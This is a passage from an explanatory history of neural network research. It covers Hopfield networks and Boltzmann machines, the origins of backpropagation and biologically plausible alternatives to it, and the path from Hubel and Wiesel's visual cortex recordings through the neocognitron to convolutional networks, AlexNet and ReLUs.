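| After all have updated | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −6 |

The inputs to units 1, 2 and 3 agree with their present states, so only unit 4 changes, whichever unit updates first. If two units are flipped, the update order determines whether the network returns to the stored pattern or ends in its exact reverse, which also has an energy of −6.

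The network must come to rest if the weights are symmetric (Tᵢⱼ = Tⱼᵢ). The part of the energy that involves unit i is then −sᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼsⱼ, where the sum is the unit's input. When a unit changes state, it takes the sign of its input, so the energy falls. The energy cannot keep falling, because the network has finitely many states.

The proof fails without symmetry. For example, if unit 1 copies unit 2, unit 2 takes the opposite of unit 1's state, and they update in turn, they never settle. Hopfield acknowledged that real neurons need not connect in both directions, so he simulated networks with at most one connection between each pair. These networks made more errors but still reached stable states. In networks of 30 units with random, asymmetric weights, most trials ended in one of two or three states, though a few ended in a cycle or wandered among similar states. The networks were small,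 but the results suggest that the memory can still roughly work without symmetry.

Hopfield found that a network of N units can hold only about 0.15N random patterns before recall becomes badly unreliable. With 100 units and 5 patterns, recall was almost always exact. With 15 patterns, about half the memories were recalled with fewer than five errors, and the rest changed into quite different patterns.

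The mathematics came from the physics of magnets. In the Ising model, physicists represent a magnet as a set of atoms that each point up or down, with a coupling between each pair. Hopfield's symmetric network is the same model with the couplings called weights. An ordinary magnet would make a poor memory because it has only two states of lowest energy, all up and all down. Hopfield needed something like a spin glass, a material whose couplings vary randomly in sign, which physicists already knew to have many stable states. Others had compared neurons with spins before him, and Cowan lists analogies with magnetic materials among the work of 1943 to 1968.

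Hopfield chose his assumptions partly on biological grounds. He rejected the synchronised updating of earlier models because there was no evidence for it in the brain, and he made feedback central. He also defended his simplifications better than McCulloch and Pitts had. Sound travels through a gas under almost any reasonable force between its molecules, and he expected the collective properties of neurons to be just as insensitive to detail. He tested this by changing some of the details. Reducing every weight to +1 or −1, for instance, lowered the network's capacity but did not destroy its memory. He extended the result to units with continuous outputs in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties like those of two-state neurons* (1984).

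### Boltzmann machines and the 2024 Nobel Prize

In the mid-1980s Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist with a degree in psychology, and Terrence Sejnowski, a physicist who had moved into neuroscience, added randomness to Hopfield's network. In their Boltzmann machine, a unit switches on with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−ΔE/τ))

where ΔE is the amount by which switching it on would lower the energy, and τ is a "temperature". If ΔE is 2, the probability is 0.88 at τ = 1 but only 0.55 at τ = 10. The randomness lets the network escape from shallow valleys. After it has run for long enough, the probability of each overall state depends only on that state's energy, according to a formula that Ludwig Boltzmann had worked out for gases in the nineteenth century.

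Some of the units are hidden, meaning that they are neither inputs nor outputs and the task does not specify what they should do. To train the machine, Hinton and Sejnowski measured how often each pair of units was on together under two conditions, first with the visible units held at the values of a training example and then with the network running freely:

Δwᵢⱼ = η(⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩held − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩free)

The first term is Hebb's rule, and the second is Hebb's rule in reverse. Changing a connection requires information only about the two units it joins, which makes the rule attractive as a model of biological learning. Statistical physics explains how these changes bring the states the network produces by itself closer to the training data. But the method was very slow because the network had to reach equilibrium.

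A faster version, the restricted Boltzmann machine, has no connections within a layer. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh used a stack of these to train a deep network. They trained the first layer on unlabelled images, used its hidden activity as data for the second layer, and repeated this for each higher layer. They then used labels to adjust the whole network. Deep networks had often trained poorly from random starting weights, and this success revived interest in them.

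Researchers training networks on large labelled datasets soon dropped the layer-by-layer stage. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020), in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, describe mathematical results that help to explain why. In simplified deep networks whose units have no threshold or curve, training time grows exponentially with depth if the initial weights are small and random. After layer-by-layer pretraining, it grows only in proportion to depth. But if the initial weight matrices are orthogonal, which means that signals keep their length as they pass through, training time does not depend on depth at all. A cheap choice of starting weights can therefore replace the elaborate procedure. (The "pretraining" of today's language models is something else, in which all layers learn together from large amounts of text.)

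The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded Hopfield and Hinton the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks. The academy emphasised their use of tools from physics, and their mathematics did rely on physics, specifically the energy function and the Boltzmann distribution. The brain was their reason for applying these tools to networks of simple units. Backpropagation, the algorithm that trains nearly all of today's networks, had a different origin.

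### What "neurally inspired" meant in 1986

Hinton also belonged to a research group around David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two psychologists who wanted to explain perception, memory and language with networks of simple units. Their two-volume book *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) became the central text of connectionism, the attempt to explain or produce intelligence with networks that store knowledge in their weights.

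In *The Architecture of Mind*, Rumelhart says the programme aims "to replace the computer metaphor with the brain metaphor". He calls its models "neurally inspired" and explains the phrase with an argument about speed. Neurons work in milliseconds, while the computer components of his day worked in nanoseconds, about a million times faster. People recognise a word or retrieve a memory in around a second, so these processes can involve only about a hundred successive steps, and the brain must do a great deal in parallel at each one. This is a good argument against explaining perception with a long serial program, but it does not favour any particular parallel network.

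Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) list other features of brains that shaped the models. Neurons are numerous, and each has thousands of connections. If every cortical neuron connected to 1,000 others in a regular lattice, no neuron would be more than four synapses from any other, which suggests that shallow networks might be enough. Learning changes the connections. Damage usually worsens performance gradually instead of stopping it, and no single part of the cortex seems to direct all the others.

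These facts are very general, and Rumelhart says that the list "does not depend on specific discoveries from neuroscience". Under the heading "PDP Models Lack Neural Realism", he admits that the models let the same unit excite some units and inhibit others, which most cortical neurons apparently do not do. The models also mostly ignore spikes, the hundreds of types of neuron and the chemicals that spread diffusely through the brain. Some features that do resemble the brain, such as roughly symmetric connections, had entered the models mostly for computational reasons.

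In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton say that physiological plausibility adds to the appeal of the models but is not its main basis, because they are cognitive scientists and value the models for psychological and computational reasons. One of these reasons is that people weigh many weak constraints at once. For example, people can read the first word of "the cat" even when its middle letter is an ambiguous shape that could also be the A in "cat", because each letter helps to identify the others.

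So the connectionists used "neurally inspired" to describe a style of computation, not particular brain circuits. They used the brain to direct their search, but acknowledged that it had not supplied their most important component, backpropagation. Rumelhart lists this mechanism, which develops internal representations in networks with several layers, among those "not known to exist in the brain".

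### Backpropagation in a two-layer network

Backpropagation solves the problem that had stopped Rosenblatt, which was how to train hidden units. When a network gives a wrong answer, the error at the output is known, but no one has specified what the hidden units should have done. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used the chain rule of calculus to calculate how each hidden unit affects the error.

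The method needs units whose output rises smoothly, since a sharp threshold has no useful slope. They used the function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which rises from 0 to 1 and whose slope is σ(a)(1 − σ(a)). Consider a network with inputs xᵢ, hidden units hⱼ and one output y:

hⱼ = σ(aⱼ), where aⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ

y = σ(c), where c = Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ + d

If t is the desired output, define the error as E = ½(y − t)². Working backwards from the output:

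1. A small change in y changes E at the rate y − t, and a small change in c changes y at the rate y(1 − y). The total c therefore affects the error at the rate δ = (y − t)y(1 − y).
2. The weight vⱼ affects c at the rate hⱼ, so ∂E/∂vⱼ = δhⱼ. For the bias d, the slope is δ.
3. The hidden unit hⱼ affects c at the rate vⱼ, and aⱼ affects hⱼ at the rate hⱼ(1 − hⱼ). Hidden unit j therefore has its own error signal, δⱼ = δvⱼhⱼ(1 − hⱼ).
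4. The weight wⱼᵢ affects aⱼ at the rate xᵢ, so ∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = δⱼxᵢ. For the bias bⱼ, the slope is δⱼ.

Each weight then moves a small distance against its slope. In a deeper network, step 3 repeats for each earlier layer, with a sum over all the units that hⱼ feeds.

XOR, which a single threshold unit cannot compute, is a good example. Two hidden units start with the weights and biases of the OR and AND units described earlier. Both have weights of 1, and their biases are −0.5 and −1.5 respectively. Let v₁ = 1, v₂ = −1 and d = 0. For the input 1, 1, the desired output is 0.

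| Forward pass | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | σ(1 + 1 − 0.5) = σ(1.5) | 0.818 |
| Hidden unit 2 | σ(1 + 1 − 1.5) = σ(0.5) | 0.622 |
| Output | σ(0.818 − 0.622) = σ(0.195) | 0.549 |

| Backward pass | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ at the output | 0.549 × 0.549 × 0.451 | 0.136 |
| Slope for v₁ | 0.136 × 0.818 | 0.111 |
| Slope for v₂ | 0.136 × 0.622 | 0.085 |
| δ₁, also the slope for each weight and the bias of unit 1 | 0.136 × 1 × 0.818 × 0.182 | 0.020 |
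| δ₂, also the slope for each weight and the bias of unit 2 | 0.136 × (−1) × 0.622 × 0.378 | −0.032 |

Subtracting these slopes, with a learning rate of 1, gives v₁ = 0.889, v₂ = −1.085 and d = −0.136. The weights into hidden unit 1 fall to 0.980, those into hidden unit 2 rise to 1.032, and the two biases become −0.520 and −1.468. A second forward pass gives an output of 0.471, closer to 0 than before.

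The same step makes another answer worse. For the input 1, 0, the output should be 1 but falls from 0.561 to 0.496. Rumelhart and colleagues therefore added up the slopes over all the training examples before changing any weight, and repeated this many times.

One of their experiments shows what hidden units can learn to represent. They took two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. The network received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "has aunt", and had to activate the right relative. They trained it on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, and it answered the other four correctly. One hidden unit had learned to distinguish the English people from the Italians, another the generations and a third the branches of the family. The inputs did not encode these categories, since each person simply had a separate input unit. The test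 was tiny, but it was evidence against Minsky and Papert's guess that work on deeper networks would be sterile.

Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that backpropagation, as it then stood, "is not a plausible model of learning in brains". But they thought its success made it worth looking for more biologically plausible ways to do gradient descent.

### Rockets, rounding errors and Freud

Engineers had used the calculation behind backpropagation before anyone applied it to neural networks. Suppose a rocket's position and speed at each moment depend on its previous state and a steering command, and an engineer wants to know how each command affects the final error. The adjoint method starts with the error at the end of the flight and works backwards, finding at each moment how a small change in the rocket's state would affect that error. This avoids simulating the flight again for every small change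 of command. Backpropagation is the same method, with layers in place of time steps and weights in place of steering commands.

According to the historical essay *Backstory of Backpropagation*, the adjoint method was well known among control theorists in the 1950s and needed only a slight generalisation to become backpropagation. Henry Kelley applied a version to flight paths in 1960. *The Origins of Backpropagation in Neural Networks*, a summary posted online by nothrowaways, credits his work as the precursor to backpropagation. Arthur Bryson published a similar method soon after Kelley. The Chessprogramming wiki also cites a 1961 paper by Stuart Dreyfus, who derived the method from the chain rule.

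Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, reached the general form in his 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors. A computer rounds the result of each operation slightly, and he wanted to know how much all these errors affect the final answer. He treated a program as a chain of elementary operations and passed through it once in reverse, working out how much each intermediate result affects the final answer. This is now called the reverse mode of automatic differentiation. Testing a million weights one at a time takes about a million forward passes, whereas the reverse method finds all million slopes with roughly the computation of a few passes. Linnainmaa's thesis was in Finnish and he did not apply the method to neural networks, so *Backstory of Backpropagation* concludes that he "has priority but no paternity".

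Paul Werbos did have brains in mind when he developed backpropagation. His 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis contains the method, which he says he had developed by 1971. According to the National Space Society's *Paul Werbos Biography*, he was looking for a biologically plausible way to implement a form of reinforcement learning, and he translated Sigmund Freud's theory of "psychic energy" into an algorithm. Werbos understood Freud to mean that if experience creates a forward association from neuron A to neuron B, a chemical representing emotional charge flows back from B to A. In backpropagation, the quantity that flows back is a derivative, which measures how much A matters to the outcome that B affects.

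In the Mind Matters interview *Dr. Paul Werbos* (2021), Werbos recalls presenting the idea to the Harvard faculty along with an account of how it fitted the brain. They told him to write his thesis on a piece of it they could understand. He did not publish the method for neural networks until about 1982, although Werbos (1988) reports that he had applied a version to a model of natural gas markets in 1981.

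The story about Freud comes from Werbos's own recollections, just as the story about psychons comes from McCulloch's. If it is accurate, an idea about the brain led directly to the algorithm. Physiologists have found no psychic energy flowing backward between neurons, and Rumelhart listed Freud's hydraulic theory, along with Aristotle's wax tablet, among outdated metaphors for the mind. Werbos used the idea as a heuristic, and the chain rule justifies the result regardless of its origin. The engineers had reached the same calculation without any theory of the mind. Werbos (2006), in *Backwards Differentiation in AD and Neural Nets*, treats the reverse mode, the adjoint method and backpropagation as names for a single procedure.

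Backpropagation spread after 1986, when Rumelhart and colleagues showed what hidden units could learn with it. They noted that David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently found variants.

### Crick's objections and weight transport

Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA and later turned to neuroscience, knew the connectionists well and had written a chapter on the cortex for their book. In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), he granted that the new algorithms had remarkable properties but found most of the networks "unrealistic in important respects".

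Crick objected mainly to the backward pass. He thought it highly unlikely that the same neurons carried out both passes, because information would have to travel rapidly backwards along each axon, from the synapses to the cell body. He considered it forced to propose a second set of neurons to carry the errors back. He also objected that a single unit in these networks could be both excitatory and inhibitory. Crick did not reject the whole approach, but he thought neuroscience needed a more brain-like algorithm that produced similar results.

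Rumelhart had suggested that virtually all the learning rules in connectionist models are variants of Hebb's rule. Formally this is close to true, because backpropagation also changes a weight by the activity of the sending unit multiplied by a quantity at the receiving unit. But in backpropagation that quantity is the error term δⱼ, which the network has to deliver from somewhere else, whereas Hebb's rule uses the receiving cell's own activity, which is already present at the synapse.

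Delivering the error signal to hidden units raises the weight transport problem, which Stephen Grossberg described in 1987. In the XOR example, the error signal for hidden unit 2 is negative because the calculation multiplies δ by v₂, the strength of the connection from that unit to the output, which is −1. If separate fibres carry the errors back, the returning connection must have the same strength and change whenever the forward connection does. Many areas of the cortex have connections in both directions, but there is no obvious way for a synapse on one cell to copy the strength of a synapse on another. Hopfield's proof also needed symmetric weights, but his network's memory got only gradually worse without them. In backpropagation, a returning weight with the wrong sign can push a hidden unit in the wrong direction.

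*Intelligence is not Artificial*, an online book by a commentator on AI, reports that Hinton acknowledged in 1989 that there was no evidence of synapses carrying signals in reverse. In 1997, Mu-ming Poo's group at the University of California, San Diego, recorded from small networks of three hippocampal neurons. According to a Newswise press release (1997), when they induced a lasting weakening at a neuron's output synapse, the weakening spread back to its input synapse. Poo called this "back propagation" and suggested that it could be part of the mechanism the algorithm needs. The experiment showed that changes can travel backwards through a neuron, but it did not show an error signal with the right sign and size for each cell.

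### Learning without copied weights

In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues addressed the weight transport problem by replacing the weights of the backward pass with fixed random numbers, a method they called feedback alignment. If the XOR network used 0.5 and 0.8 in the backward pass instead of v₁ = 1 and v₂ = −1, the error signal for hidden unit 1 would be 0.010 instead of 0.020, which is too small but has the right sign. The signal for hidden unit 2 would be 0.026 instead of −0.032, so that unit's weights would at first change in the wrong direction.

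The network can still learn, because the forward weights adapt to the random ones. The hidden units receive corrections in proportion to the feedback weights, so their activity comes to reflect those weights. The forward weights are updated by multiplying the error by this activity, so each one gradually moves towards the sign of its feedback weight. The corrections only have to point within 90 degrees of the true slope. On handwritten digits, Lillicrap and colleagues reached an error of about 2 per cent, as good as backpropagation in the same network.

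In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested feedback alignment and several related methods on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories that is a harder test than handwritten digits. Random guessing on ImageNet is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. They used networks without weight sharing, since separate synapses have no known way to keep identical strengths. Backpropagation had an error of about 71 per cent, and feedback alignment about 93 per cent. Variants of target propagation, which sends each layer a desired activity instead of a slope, did worse, at about 98 per cent or more. Even backpropagation did poorly, so the restricted networks were a handicap for every method, but the gap between the methods was far larger than on digits.

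Feedback connections can also learn to match the forward ones instead of staying random. In 2019 Mohamed Akrout and colleagues revived a rule for this that John Kolen and Jordan Pollack had proposed in 1994. Each forward connection and its returning partner change by the same amount, without copying, because both changes depend on the same two activities. Both weights also decay by the same small percentage at each step. The equal changes don't affect the difference between the weights, so the decay steadily shrinks it. If v₂ starts at −1 and its partner at 0.8, the difference is 1.8. With a decay of 1 per cent per step, it falls to 0.66 after 100 steps and 0.012 after 500. Networks trained this way nearly matched backpropagation on ImageNet. Weight transport is therefore a weaker objection than it seemed in 1989, although the rule still assumes that every connection has a partner and that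 errors travel separately from ordinary signals.

Other researchers have tried to train networks without a separate backward pass. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the units settle into a state that reduces the prediction errors before the weights change. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that such a network can approximate backpropagation with local, Hebbian weight changes. In a 2024 benchmark, Luca Pinchetti and colleagues found that predictive coding matched backpropagation in small image networks but became less accurate in deeper ones, where backpropagation improved. Francesco Innocenti and colleagues reported in 2025 that scaling the weights differently let them train predictive coding networks of up to 128 layers, with competitive accuracy on simple image tasks.

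Hinton's 2022 forward-forward algorithm instead trains each layer to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data. In 2025 Xing Chen and colleagues published a version that reached 98.7 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and about 81 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The best networks trained with backpropagation exceed 99 per cent on CIFAR-10, though they first learn from much larger image collections. Developers of large language models still train them with backpropagation.

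These results measure how well a rule works in a machine. The brain might still use a rule that fails on ImageNet, since animals do not learn from a million labelled photographs, and it might have no counterpart to a rule that succeeds. Experiments on animals test more directly which rule the brain uses. In a 2023 preprint, Valerio Francioni and colleagues trained mice to turn a striped image on a screen by changing the activity of about ten neurons in the cortex. The experimenters chose which neurons turned the image towards the target and which turned it away, so they knew what each cell should learn to do. Signals in the cells' dendrites carried information about reward and error, and the sign of these signals depended on each neuron's role. A single reward signal broadcast to all cells could not produce that difference. Backpropagation could, but so could target propagation and some forms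 of reinforcement learning.

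## From the visual cortex to convolutional networks, 1959–2012

The usual example of neuroscience helping AI is the convolutional network, a layered network that dominated computer vision in the 2010s. In the standard account, engineers copied its design from the visual cortex. A Stanford lecture on models of vision still presents the parts of each layer as "basic neural-like operations", under the heading "What We Learned from V1" (V1 is the first visual area of the cortex). The standard account begins with David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from cats, which later won them a Nobel Prize.

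### Simple and complex cells

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the retina where light can change how the neuron fires. Cells in the retina and in the relay station between the eye and the cortex have round fields. Light in the centre excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the reverse.

In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) described 303 cortical cells, none of which had a round field of this kind. They projected spots, bars and edges onto a screen in front of each anaesthetised cat while a fine tungsten electrode recorded the spikes of single cells. Finding the right stimulus for a cell occasionally took several hours.

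They classified 233 of the cells as simple. In the typical simple field, excitatory and inhibitory regions lie side by side with straight boundaries between them. Diffuse light over the whole field has almost no effect, because the two kinds of region cancel each other out. The cell responds best to a bar or edge in the right place and at the right angle. Tilting the bar by more than 5 or 10 degrees usually weakens the response greatly or abolishes it.

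The other 70 cells were complex. They also needed a stimulus in a particular orientation, but its exact position mattered much less. One of them responded to a vertical edge anywhere in a region about 16 degrees long, roughly eight times the width of a thumb at arm's length. Maps made with small spots of light predicted the behaviour of simple cells quite well, but they could not predict this response.

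Hubel and Wiesel suggested how the cortex might build such cells. If several relay cells with round fields arranged along a line all excite the same cortical cell, that cell will have an elongated field. If several simple cells with the same orientation but staggered positions all excite another cell, that cell will respond wherever the edge falls. The first step is roughly an AND and the second roughly an OR. Hubel and Wiesel inferred these connections from the cells' responses without tracing them, and warned that the schemes "should not be interpreted literally".

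### The neocognitron

Kunihiko Fukushima, a researcher at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, hoped to learn about the brain by building a network that recognised patterns as well as people do. His earlier network, the cognitron, treated the same pattern in two places as two different patterns. In *Neocognitron* (1980), he set out to correct this with a structure modelled on Hubel and Wiesel's scheme.

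The neocognitron alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells, named after simple and complex cells. Each S-cell detects a feature in a small area of the layer below. Each C-cell receives input from S-cells that detect the same feature at neighbouring positions, and responds strongly if at least one of them does. In Fukushima's simulation, three pairs of layers followed an input of 16 by 16 points. The later S-cells combined simple features into more complicated ones, and each C-cell in the last layer covered the whole input.

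Each layer contained 24 "cell-planes". All the S-cells in a plane had the same pattern of input weights, shifted from one position to the next. The first S-layer therefore had 6,144 cells but only 24 different sets of weights. To keep the copies identical during learning, Fukushima used a procedure with no teacher:

1. Show the network a pattern and find the S-cells that respond most strongly in each small area.
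2. Choose at most one of these winners from each plane.
3. Strengthen the winner's active inputs, much as Hebb's rule would.
4. Make the same change to every other cell in the plane.

Fukushima showed the network the digits 0 to 4 in random positions, 20 times each. Afterwards, each digit activated one C-cell in the last layer wherever it appeared, and the network also recognised some distorted and noisy versions. It could learn all ten digits only if he adjusted the parameters and presented the patterns carefully. He thought more planes would help, but his computer did not have enough memory for him to try this.

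Fukushima wrote that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy "does not hold in its original form", because physiologists had found complex cells that receive input directly from the relay station, but he kept it as a description of the main flow of information. The identical weights were one of his "basic hypotheses". He said that nobody knew whether real synapses develop this way, or by what mechanism they could.

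### Convolution

Each S-plane looks for one feature everywhere in the image. Stripped of Fukushima's inhibitory cells, this operation is convolution. Take a small grid of weights, called a kernel:

| | |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 |

Place it over the top left corner of an image, multiply each pixel by the weight that covers it, and add the results. Then move the kernel one pixel along and repeat until it has covered every position. In a 4-by-4 image whose left half is dark (0) and right half is light (1), the kernel meets the boundary at its second position in each row:

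(−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 2

Over a uniformly light area, the total is −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Engineers call the grid of outputs a feature map. Here it has three rows and three columns because the kernel fits in three positions in each direction.

| Image | Each row of the image | Each row of the feature map | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge in the middle | 0 0 1 1 | 0 2 0 | 2 |
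| Edge one pixel to the left | 0 1 1 1 | 2 0 0 | 2 |
| Uniform light | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 | 0 |

A horizontal edge also gives 0 everywhere. The kernel thus behaves like a simple cell with one inhibitory and one excitatory region, an arrangement that Hubel and Wiesel found in 17 of their cells. When the edge moves, the response moves with it. Max pooling, which takes the largest output in an area, discards the exact position, as a complex cell does. LeCun (2010) describes a typical stage of a convolutional network as a bank of such filters, a nonlinear function and a pooling step.

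In general, the output at row r and column c is:

y(r, c) = f(Σᵢ Σⱼ w(i, j) x(r + i, c + j) + b)

The weights w depend on the position within the kernel but not on r or c, so the network applies the same few weights across the whole image, which is called weight sharing. In the example, the 36 connections share 4 weights.

### What weight sharing saved in 1989

Yann LeCun, Bernhard Boser and their colleagues combined this structure with backpropagation in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989). They trained a network on 7,291 handwritten digits from envelopes that had passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office, and tested it on another 2,007.

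The input was an image of 16 by 16 pixels. The first hidden layer had 12 feature maps of 8 by 8 units, or 768 units in all. Each unit received input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels and had a bias, which makes 26 connections per unit and 19,968 altogether. The 64 units in a map shared their 25 weights but kept separate biases, so training had to set 12 × 25 = 300 weights and 768 biases. The table compares this with two other ways of connecting the same 768 units:

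| First hidden layer | Connections | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit sees the whole image | 197,376 | 197,376 |
| Every unit sees one patch, with its own weights | 19,968 | 19,968 |
| Every unit sees one patch, with shared weights | 19,968 | 1,068 |

Restricting each unit to a patch cuts the number of free parameters by a factor of about 10, and sharing the weights cuts it by a further factor of nearly 19. A network with fewer parameters needs fewer training examples before it can handle new ones.

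The whole network had 64,660 connections and 9,760 free parameters. It misclassified 102 of the test digits, or 5.0 per cent. A network with one hidden layer of 40 units, each connected to every pixel, got 8.1 per cent wrong. It had 10,690 parameters, only about a tenth more, so the number of parameters can't explain much of the difference. The constraints let LeCun and colleagues build a much larger network, better suited to images, with a similar number of parameters. This was a single comparison, however, and it doesn't show how much local patches and shared weights each contributed, because the 40-unit network lacked both.

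They justified the design mostly with arguments about images. A feature that is useful in one place is likely to be useful elsewhere, and its exact position rarely affects which digit it belongs to. They cited Fukushima on combining local features, but for weight sharing they cited Rumelhart's group, which had used it in a network that distinguished a T from a C. They left out Fukushima's C-layers and instead had neighbouring units in a map take input from patches two pixels apart, which lost some information about position without a separate pooling step.

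### AlexNet and its successors

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered convolutional networks of a design now called AlexNet in the annual ImageNet competition, in which programs had five guesses at the main object in each photograph. Their entry, which averaged the predictions of several networks, was wrong on 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the best competing entry.

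AlexNet had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Because of weight sharing, the convolutional layers held only about 4 per cent of the network's 60 million parameters. The basic design was recognisably that of 1989, but Krizhevsky and his colleagues had far more data (1.2 million labelled photographs), graphics processors that made the training practical, and several newer techniques, including dropout. The result persuaded most computer vision researchers to switch to deep networks, and by 2015 deeper convolutional networks had brought the error below 4 per cent.

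Convolutional networks have since lost their dominance. In 2020, researchers at Google introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into small squares and lets each square draw on information from every other, starting in the first layer. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million. The assumptions about images built into convolutional networks were most useful when data were scarce. Engineers still use these networks, especially where computing power is limited. The largest of the DINOv3 vision models that Meta released in 2025 was a transformer, but the company also trained smaller convolutional networks to imitate it.

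### Gershman's objection

Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain*, accepts that studies of the visual system inspired convolutional networks. But he argues that the networks relied from the beginning on the assumption that the receptive fields in a convolutional layer are shifted copies of one another, and that the recordings contradicted this.

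His main evidence is the first of the cat papers, Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*. The fields it describes varied in several ways:

- *Shape.* Some had a long, narrow centre with extensive flanks, and others had a large centre with narrow flanks. In many, the two flanks differed in size and shape, and some fields had only two regions.
- *Size.* They ranged from 4 to 10 degrees.
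- *Eye preference.* Thirty-six cells responded to only one eye. Nine responded to either eye, often more strongly to one than to the other.

The cells also differed in their baseline firing rates and responses to movement, but the neocognitron and its descendants left out these differences. Gershman adds that Hubel and Wiesel found in 1974 that receptive fields are larger farther from the centre of gaze, so a field at the edge of vision is not a copy of one at the centre.

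Gershman points out that the false assumption was extremely useful. If the fields are shifted copies of one another, the units can share weights, so training has far fewer parameters to set. An engineer who followed the recordings more faithfully would have had to give up weight sharing. Gershman concludes that the biological implausibility of convolutional networks may have been an asset for AI.

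Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Units in a convolutional layer must have the same kind of field only within a feature map, or plane. Fukushima's network had 24 planes in each layer, so cells with narrow and broad centres could belong to different planes. Variety among cells contradicts the assumption only if the available kinds of field depend on position in the image. The lack of eye preference is also more an omission than a contradiction, because a network that receives one flat image has no separate input from two eyes.

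The change in size does depend on position, and here Gershman's case is stronger than he makes it. He notes that Fukushima did not cite the 1974 paper, but Fukushima did cite the 1962 paper, in which Hubel and Wiesel had already emphasised that fields tend to grow with distance from the area of sharpest vision. They also inferred that the cortex devotes disproportionately more space to that area, whereas a convolutional network treats every part of the image alike.

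### Which parts came from the cortex

Local receptive fields can reasonably be called a contribution from biology. Hubel and Wiesel published first, Fukushima said that he was following them, and LeCun's group cited Fukushima. Fukushima got the idea from biology, though engineers might have found local features without it, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually related.

Fukushima borrowed the alternation of feature detection and pooling more specifically from neuroscience, and named his two cell types after the cortical ones. He based their wiring on Hubel and Wiesel's hypothesis, which was useful to engineers even though he already knew it was incomplete as physiology. The general plan of building complicated features from simpler ones came from the same hypothesis. Fukushima extended this plan beyond the stages Hubel and Wiesel had described, partly because other physiologists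 had found cells in monkeys that responded to shapes such as the silhouette of a hand.

Weight sharing has a weaker basis in the cortex, though there was some hint of it there. The simple cells that supposedly feed a complex cell have similar fields at staggered positions. Hubel and Wiesel also found columns of cells that share an orientation, and thought that the cortex covers each small region of the visual field with one orientation after another. This is roughly like having every feature detector at every position. But in a convolutional network the copies are exact, and, as Sinz (2019) puts it, the weights change "for all locations at once". An animal that moves its eyes might instead learn similar detectors separately at each position, because each part of its retina would be exposed to similar edges over time. Weight sharing avoids this separate learning.

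The exact form of weight sharing therefore came from engineers' reasoning about images. A 3 is still a 3 when it moves to the left, regardless of what kind of brain or machine processes it. In the first layer of the 1989 network, local receptive fields removed about 177,000 parameters. Weight sharing then removed about 19,000 more, which was a larger proportional reduction.

Gershman shows that copying the cortex more closely would have been a mistake, but weight sharing reduces the number of weights only when receptive fields are smaller than the image. A kernel as large as the image fits in only one position, so its weights can't be reused elsewhere. The engineers got small receptive fields from Fukushima, who got them from Hubel and Wiesel. The vision transformer still applies the same weights to every small square of the image, but it drops the gradual widening of receptive fields from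 layer to layer that Fukushima took from the cortex.

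## Brain-inspired parts in deep learning, 2010–2026

AlexNet also contained two newer parts that textbooks often explain with biology: rectified linear units and dropout.

### Rectified linear units

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns its total if the total is positive and 0 otherwise:

f(a) = max(0, a)

In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio argued that ReLU resembles a cortical neuron more closely than the S-shaped function σ that Rumelhart's group had used. A neuron with too little input does not fire, whereas σ(0) is 0.5, which corresponds to a neuron firing at half its maximum rate with no input. They also cited estimates that only 1 to 4 per cent of the brain's neurons are active at once. Their trained ReLU networks were much less sparse than this, with 68 to 83 per cent of the hidden outputs at exactly 0.

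The practical reason for using ReLUs is that they help preserve the error signal during backpropagation. Backpropagation multiplies this signal by a unit's slope at every layer, and the slope of σ is never more than 0.25. Over ten layers, the slopes shrink the signal by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million, though large weights can offset this. An active ReLU has a slope of 1, which leaves the signal unchanged. Krizhevsky and his colleagues found that a small convolutional network with ReLUs reached a 25 per cent training error on CIFAR-10 six times faster than one with S-shaped units.

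The ReLU has biological roots. In Chicago, Householder had already modelled nerve fibres that responded in proportion to their input above a threshold, and Fukushima had used the function since 1969. But engineers changed it freely once they understood how it affected gradients. The "leaky" ReLU returns a small negative number for a negative total so that its slope is never zero, although no neuron can fire at a negative rate. Many language models now use SwiGLU, which multiplies two weighted sums after applying a nonlinear function to one of them. Noam Shazeer, who proposed it in 2020, credited its success to "divine benevolence" and offered no other explanation.

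### Dropout

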